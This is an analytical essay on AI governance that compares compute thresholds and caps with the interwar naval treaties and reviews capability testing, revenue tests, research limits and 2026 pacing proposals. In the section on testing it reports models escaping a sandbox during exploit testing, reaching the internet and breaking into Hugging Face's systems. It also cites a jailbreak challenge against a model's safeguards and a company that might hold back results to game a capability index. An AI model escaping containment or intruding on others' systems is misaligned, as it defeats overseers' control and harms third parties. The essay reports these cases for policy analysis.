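The naval treaties fixed a ratio between fleets. If every navy's aircraft had improved at the same speed, the American, British and Japanese carrier forces would have kept their 10:10:6 ratio, even though each could do more damage. Improvement threatened the agreement mainly when one navy learned faster than another, as the Americans did with deck handling.

The draft AI treaties set a ceiling instead of a ratio between countries, because their drafters want to stop anyone from building a sufficiently dangerous system. If every developer learns to do the same work with a third of the compute, the ratio stays the same but the ceiling fails. Uncounted software is therefore a bigger problem for an AI cap than uncounted aircraft were for the Washington Treaty.

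Daley considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. He calls this a weaker bargain than a cap. Like a cap, it would lose coverage as smaller runs became more capable, but the loss would matter less because each side would still learn roughly how large an effort the other was making.

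### Copying

A government that wanted more bombers had to build each one in a factory, and the Allies in Germany could count them by maker and type. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy the same night an inspector counts the existing copies, so the inspector would learn nothing useful from the count. DeepSeek-V3's parameters fill about 700 gigabytes, which an office connection of one gigabit per second can send in about an hour and a half. An improved training method may fit in a research paper.

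Freethink's *Governing AGI* gives the example of a numerical limit the United States tried on software in the 1990s, when it capped the encryption keys in exported programs at 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which made it hard to guess on the computers of the time, but in January 1997 a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations. Programmers outside the United States could also write strong encryption themselves, so the rule mostly handicapped American sellers. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

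Easy copying therefore strengthens the case for counting hardware, because it makes limits on software so weak. It also makes leaving software unrestricted riskier. A better bomber gave an advantage to the country that could manufacture it, but a better training method helps anyone who has chips once it leaks or is published.

### Software has no airfields

Japan could base torpedo bombers on islands without using any carrier tonnage. AI software has no equivalent way around a hardware limit, because every calculation needs a processor, and a handful of factories make the chips that can train a leading model. This is the strongest reason to think that a hardware limit would work better for AI than it did for naval aviation.

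The closest equivalent to an airfield is a site small enough to fall under the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Running at full speed, a hundred such sites could together perform the draft's prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about a week, using chips worth about $50 million in total. In practice they would take much longer, because chips working on one model must exchange data constantly and the links between sites are slow.

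Developers are learning to train models over slow links. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 machines of eight H100s each, spread over three continents. Each machine was small enough to fall below the draft's chip limit. The run used about 1 trillion tokens of text, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token it took about 6×10^22 FLOP. That is above the draft's approval line, but a government could not have found the run by looking for a large building. The draft's restriction on research into scattered training is meant to close this gap.

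### Chips that improve the software

Navies used carriers to learn how to handle aircraft on deck, but carriers contributed very little to the design of engines and wings. That work happened in factories and in wind tunnels like NACA's, which the treaty did not restrict.

AI researchers mostly test an idea by training a model with it, so they use chips for research as well as for the finished product. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training runs of models it released. A limit on a company's total compute would therefore slow its software progress too, whereas no limit on carriers could have slowed the development of aircraft.

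A limit on the size of each training run would have a much weaker effect. A developer who may not train a model with 10^25 FLOP can use the same chips for a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP. Small experiments can miss improvements that help much more at large scale, such as the transformer. But a company that cannot use its chips for one large model has a strong incentive to use them to find more efficient ways to train a smaller one.

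Automating AI research would strengthen both effects. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they could be close to doing this. An automated researcher could make a fixed compute threshold obsolete faster than a human team could. It would also run on chips, so a government that limited the total number of chips would also limit the number of automated researchers.

### Testing what a model can do

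Once a developer has trained a model, other people can test it directly for dangerous abilities. A law could therefore in principle apply to a model that can plan a cyberattack, regardless of the resources used to train it. Aircraft could be tested too, but the Allies' performance limits for Germany restricted fast airliners as well as bombers, because speed was only an indirect measure of military use.

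Failing to find an ability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it. The model may do better with different instructions, more computing per question, or tools that the testers did not give it. Similarly, failing to get past a model's safeguards does not prove that they are secure. Finke describes a 2025 trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none of them got all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten within five days.

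A capable model can also interfere with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models broke out through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, concluded that the AI company Hugging Face might have the answers, and got into its systems.

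Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare testing AI models with nuclear inspection. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts from both sides could check that measurement against an agreed standard. No test of an AI model can be checked that way yet, so the ability to test models only partly supports rules based on capability.

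### The case for counting compute, and the reply

The case for regulating AI by compute requires that governments can check compute, that they can do so early enough to act, and that the alternatives are worse. It does not require compute to be a good measure of capability. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which intelligence agencies could look for through sales records, power consumption and informants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on rules for training that needs very many chips, because verifying such rules seems relatively feasible. Its model is nuclear arms control, which has been monitored internationally for more than 50 years.

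Compute tracks capability to some extent. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to look first at the developers with the most compute, but it does not show that a given amount of compute always produces the same ability. Algorithms and data improved as compute grew, so the correlation partly reflects their effect. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a carrier's ability, as the difference between *Ranger* and *Lexington* showed.

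*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The physical handling could be similar, but a fixed limit on quantity would suit chips less well. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, whereas the number of chips needed for a given ability falls every year. Chips also have many harmless uses, so inspectors have to find out how the chips are used as well as where they are.

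That second task exposes secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the transparency that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Their account of why arms control is rare informs both Daley's essay and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Daley thinks that in AI, better analysis of chip records would catch more cheating but would also let the inspecting side infer more about its rival's methods, so the rival would want to reveal less.

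He cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. The United States then carried out more than 600 underground tests before it stopped in 1992. This case, in which governments limited what they could verify and left the rest free, is at least as close to AI as the carrier cap is. Unlike the exemption for aircraft in 1922, the exemption for underground tests also let each side keep improving the weapon at issue.

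Compute is therefore a defensible way to decide whom to examine, but a much weaker final measure of danger. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take a similar view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), and want any threshold to come with a way to update it.

### Remedies for an outdated threshold

#### Thresholds that officials can lower

The obvious remedy is to let officials lower the compute threshold as software improves, without new legislation or a new treaty, but the rule would soon cover people it was never meant for. The table shows where the threshold would have to be if efficiency triples each year and a regulator wants to keep covering any model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP today. The costs assume that an H100 rents for a constant $2 an hour and runs at half its rated speed.

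| Years from now | Threshold needed (FLOP) | Chip rental for a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 1.2×10^23 | $140,000 |
| 6 | 1.4×10^22 | $15,000 |

After six years the rule would cover experiments that a university department could pay for. Long before that, it would become hard to verify, because a $15,000 run does not need a visible data centre. Lowering the threshold can keep it both verifiable and tied to a fixed ability for a few years, but after that a government would have to choose between the two unless software progress slows.

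#### Triggers from tested capability

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and a finding by one company could lead the others to pause too. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Capability tests do not go out of date when algorithms improve. But they come after a model has been trained, when someone can already steal it. They also require giving inspectors deep access, which brings back the secrecy problem. Finke notes that nobody has yet specified capability thresholds that a determined developer could not get around, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published by Persuasion in June 2026, dismisses pre-release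 tests as far short of what the danger requires.

A low compute threshold could decide which developers have to test their models, and the results could decide which duties follow. The EU already comes close to this, since the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class on grounds other than compute. This arrangement can tolerate an inaccurate threshold, because a developer who crossed it would have to run a round of tests but would not lose the model.

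#### The size of the developer

Illinois's SB 315 applies a revenue test, and California's SB 53 combines one with its compute threshold. Accountants already check revenue, and better algorithms do not make the test less effective. A revenue test also exempts universities and small firms, which would help if officials lowered the compute threshold.

A revenue test fails for developers that sell little. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring and had no product on sale. A government laboratory might have no revenue. A test of research spending would catch the start-up but not a secret state project, and research spending would be as hard to compare across countries as the military budgets that Britain wanted to limit in 1930. Tests of size suit national law, where the state can inspect a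 company's books, much better than a treaty between rivals.

#### Limits on algorithm research

Only a limit on research addresses the reason thresholds become outdated. For aircraft, the equivalent would have been a ban on NACA's compressed-air wind tunnel, whose results served airliners as well as torpedo planes. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A mistake in either direction is harmful.

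Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing losses on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely has little reason to accept a ban on publishing mathematics. In the United States, the agreement's article on research would also face a constitutional objection, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

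#### Scheduled technical reviews

The Washington Treaty's review came after eight years. If software efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute cap would by then permit what had needed 6,561 times as much compute at the start. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension, and a new organisation that would use those five years to work out when development could safely resume. Over five years the factor would be 243. Finke is concerned with when to raise the cap, but at that rate it would already be loosening without being changed, so the agreement would also need a shorter interval for lowering it.

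Frequent reviews have drawbacks too. Every review gives a government that has moved ahead a chance to refuse the change. Finke points out that a known end date also lets companies prepare to race when it comes. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may move on before negotiators finish, as happened with the Allies' revised speed and load limits for German aircraft.

Hardware limits in AI would also lose their effect quickly once a treaty ended, because data centres, like bombers, can be built much faster than battleships. After the naval limits lapsed, Japan needed four years to build a new battleship. Finke reports that builders have completed a leading AI data centre in about four months, and he sets the same notice period for withdrawing from his agreement.

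### What the calls for pacing would measure

In 2026 the debate moved from limiting the size of models to limiting how fast they improve. The employees' July letter calls for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development but does not name anything to measure. The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form they should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

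Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wants outside evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Ferguson (2026) quotes these steps in *AIpocalypse Now* and is openly sceptical of how quickly everyone agreed. Slowing capability improvements would require measuring them, and the evaluators are the obvious people to do that.

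*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, makes the most definite proposal. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. Auditors would check the shares, and companies would publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work so that they could not secretly use it to build stronger models. The government would measure capability, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the minimum share. The index is a combined test score developed from work by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

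The plan is meant to control capability, using compute as the quantity that auditors can check. The naval equivalent would be to measure each fleet's striking power every year and adjust its tonnage limit to match, which no interwar conference attempted. The plan depends on an accurate index. A company that wanted to keep its allowance could hold back its best results, and the index would need new tests as models mastered the old ones.

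In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. Both would make chips easier to count. Governments could do both now, before they agree on an aim, and both would be useful whether they later wanted a cap, advance warning or a slower pace.
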